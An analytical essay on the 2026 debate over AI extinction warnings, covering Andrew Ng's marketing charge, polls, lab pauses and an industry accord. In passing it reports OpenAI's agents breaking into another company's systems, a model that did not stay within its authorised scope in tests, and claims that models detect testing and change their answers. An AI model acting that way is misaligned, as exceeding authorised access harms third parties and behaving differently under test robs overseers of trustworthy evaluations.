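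Aviation also owes much of its safety to law, since an airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry passengers. The comparison therefore doesn't support Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who in September rejected a broad slowdown, arguing that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". Huang thought companies could move quickly and pause when a system wasn't safe, but this leaves the decision to the company that loses money by pausing.

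Ng also compared AI to a hammer. Nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and he thought people should likewise hold "the humans that are driving the AI responsible". He warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". Ball makes a similar complaint about press reports that the model had "gone rogue". He cites the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that an independent report on the incident described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but did not describe the companies as being in charge and having norms to follow. Both men are right that talk of rogue machines can excuse careless companies. But someone can be responsible for a thing that acts unpredictably, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites, so OpenAI can be to blame for the break-in even if its agents were hard to control.

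#### From extinction to jobs

At the same conference, Ng said businesses had "hyped up AI job loss" to look more powerful or get attention, according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*. In 2017, he had accused people of using the fear of killer robots to "whitewash" job losses, which he then considered the real problem.

Ng may have changed his mind because of the evidence. In the United States, job postings for software developers, whose work AI has affected most, rose by nearly 15% between February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise, so it helped beginners less. Still, Ng now attributes warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction to the same motive.

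### Who counts as an expert

Philip Ball, a science writer, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he objects that people treated them as authorities on the future of humanity because they worked in AI. He thinks working in the industry makes them less reliable. Senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that anybody who ignored such experts would have to be a "moron". According to Ball, nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a figure Ball suspects had no basis. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking incident and told a story that Ball thought he could have made up himself without inside knowledge.

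Prospect quotes Emily Bender, who criticised the 2023 pause letter, lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The article says that journalists uncritically believe people from the industry, whether those people promise a utopia or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies.

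Ball and Bender are right about the forecasts. Whether an AI system could kill everyone depends on biology, infrastructure, politics and military security as well as computing, and a researcher learns little about the other four from three years of pretraining work. AI researchers also have a poor record of forecasting progress in their own field.

Coxon is a better source on what he saw at work. He told Axios that models now routinely detect when they are being tested and take this into account in their answers. A safety test is less informative if the system behaves differently during tests, so his observation matters even if his forecast is a guess. Journalists could have pressed him harder on this. They could also have asked Huang how he arrived at his "0% chance" of doomsday, a figure he gave with even more confidence and has a commercial reason to believe.

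Ball also repeats the distraction claim, citing fraud, deepfakes and stolen artwork as problems lawmakers should deal with urgently. Jack Stilgoe of University College London argued in the Prospect article that if governments build regulations around "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". But by then the OpenAI break-in was a present harm, and a rule requiring labs to secure their agents would have suited both Stilgoe and Coxon.

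### Publicity, investors and moats

In New Delhi, Ng repeated his claim that companies talk up the danger to get publicity, impress investors and persuade regulators to block free models. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also argues that the warnings can help sell the technology.

Steve Eisman, an investor famous for profiting from the 2008 financial crisis, said on CNBC that AI companies are nervous because they have no "moats", or lasting advantages over competitors, and want regulation to supply them. The companies did have reason to be nervous, since rivals were giving capable models away. But Eisman's theory fits the executives better than it fits Coxon, the employee who started the argument. Coxon had already left, and a temporary ban on improving models would have stopped the labs from doing what their investors were paying for.

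Ng's phrase "wave of PR" could mean an organised campaign or several companies taking advantage of the same moment. Constantin takes him to mean a campaign, and says that The Next Web's own reporting found "imitation rather than coordination". Within days of Coxon's post, technology workers were parodying it, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones. This suggests the post spread much as other viral posts do. Companies could still have profited from the attention without organising it.

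Kantrowitz replied most directly to the charge that the warnings were marketing. If this was marketing, he wrote, "it's a massive failure". He thought the warnings hurt the labs, because politicians were using them to demand hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. He agreed with Ng that predictions of extinction are science fiction for now, and thought that putting a percentage on them only makes guesses look mathematical, but he also thought many people in Silicon Valley believe the predictions.

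Kantrowitz's argument that the warnings failed as marketing depends on whether they reduced a company's value by more than the publicity raised it. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. As a rough calculation, suppose the warnings raised the chance of a long government pause by one percentage point, and such a pause would halve the company's value. The expected loss would be 1% × 50% × $1.4 trillion, or $7 billion. The company would still gain if the publicity raised its value by more than 0.5%. If the warnings raised the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, the publicity would have to add more than 5%. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so Kantrowitz can't be sure that the warnings failed.

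Months of alarming news don't seem to have frightened off investors. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. Its annualised revenue was reportedly near $70 billion by the end of September, up from more than $40 billion in a mid-August report, although the $70 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI had started releasing a much better model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which is a more obvious reason for the growth than fear of extinction. Still, the growth shows that the news hadn't ruined the business.

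### What the labs did

In these months, executives sometimes accepted losses to reduce the danger, as one would expect if they believed it was real. They also made gestures that required little sacrifice, which is what they would prefer if they only wanted to look powerful or responsible.

| Act | Likely cost | How it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon left before his shares vested | The shares | Attention and future work |
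| Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace | Little until a slowdown began, but it encouraged people who wanted a pause | A joint slowdown could protect the leading labs' position |
| OpenAI paused training and shelved a model | Lost time and delayed sales | It could prevent another break-in and the lawsuits that might follow |
| Altman ruled out a share offering in 2026 | Later access to public investors | It spared OpenAI public scrutiny in a difficult year |
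| Six companies signed a White House accord | Very little, since nobody could enforce it | It could make a binding law seem less urgent |

#### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating pace across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

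Whether coordination would hurt the labs depends on who takes part. If only the leaders slow down, their competitors catch up and the leaders lose any lasting advantage they have. If everyone has to slow down, the leaders stay ahead and can spend less on the race. Kommersant notes that an agreement among the largest firms to hold back their products might even count as illegal collusion under American antitrust law. That may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable way to work together".

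Anthropic did not slow down on its own, and launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. Its refusal to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 is also hard to reconcile with the promise to let evaluators in, though the company can more easily accept an evaluator it invites than one from a government.

TechCentral.ie found a similar tension at OpenAI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted international coordination on AI to become "a top priority for governments". But a couple of weeks earlier, Altman had joined Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the American government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach to regulation. The article concludes that governments could coordinate on minimal oversight. This also poses a problem for Ng and Eisman, because companies that wanted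 heavy regulation to crush their competitors would have had little reason to support a hands-off approach. On 9 September, however, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

#### The pauses and the accord

OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain as publicity, because a company that wanted only to sound dangerous could have published alarming test results and sold the model anyway. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says it stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after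 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

But OpenAI had reasons to pause that were unrelated to extinction. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining the whole industry. Most businesses would stop to fix a product that kept attacking other people's systems. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra two days after classifying it as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, though only a small group could use its full hacking abilities. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing control of its agents in the near future, but much weaker evidence that it believed the agents might kill everyone.

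The accord of 29 September is even weaker evidence of anyone's beliefs. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, unlike California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. Nvidia and Meta signed even though their leaders had opposed a slowdown, so signing doesn't show whether a company's leaders fear extinction or dismiss the risk.

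### Whether the public believed the warnings

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, asking why some AI leaders warn of human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought these leaders genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem powerful or important. Both can be true, so making respondents choose was a little unfair to Ng. The poll also ended two days before his Bloomberg interview, so it can't show whether he persuaded anyone.

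In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. More respondents wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough (48%) than to continue it for the benefits (31%). Supporters of both main candidates in the 2024 election leaned the same way. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause. The figures for Trump voters were 60% and 44%, although Trump himself had said he was not concerned about extinction, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

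This fear predates Coxon. In an October 2025 survey, 53% of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, only 27% thought extinction likely, according to Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The polls used different wording and surveyed different groups, so the figures don't show that fear fell by half and then rose again.

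More interestingly, Jain found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and still didn't put it in their top two. Some AI researchers seem to treat their own estimates in much the same way. If people acted as though they believed these answers, AI would have dominated American politics before Coxon wrote anything. The answers may reflect general unease more than considered belief.

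Politico's pollsters also found unease outside the United States. In Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. More than half of respondents in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In another survey in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could think so because of jobs or data centres, so this result is weaker evidence of concern about extinction.

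### From warnings to demands for a pause

Politicians responded within days. US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause in development two days after Coxon's post, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invited the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development.

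These responses fit Kantrowitz's view better than Ng's. Compulsory tests might protect large companies from small ones, as Ng fears, but a pause would hurt frontier companies first. If those companies had encouraged the fear to get rules that suited them, they were losing control of what people asked for.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of a system that improved itself without limits. Meta's leaders had been among the industry's most dismissive of such warnings. Wang said that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats his post as an implicit reaction to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved, with Claude's help, the Riemann hypothesis,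 one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The claim has not yet been confirmed.

Wang, Zuckerberg's head of AI, was now saying that the industry had to change course, although Zuckerberg had seen no need for a coordinated slowdown only two months earlier. Wang's post could be read as an advertisement, because it also promised that AI would soon outperform the best people in nearly every field, but that seems unlikely given how far it departed from Meta's position. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari took the warning at face value and replied by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.
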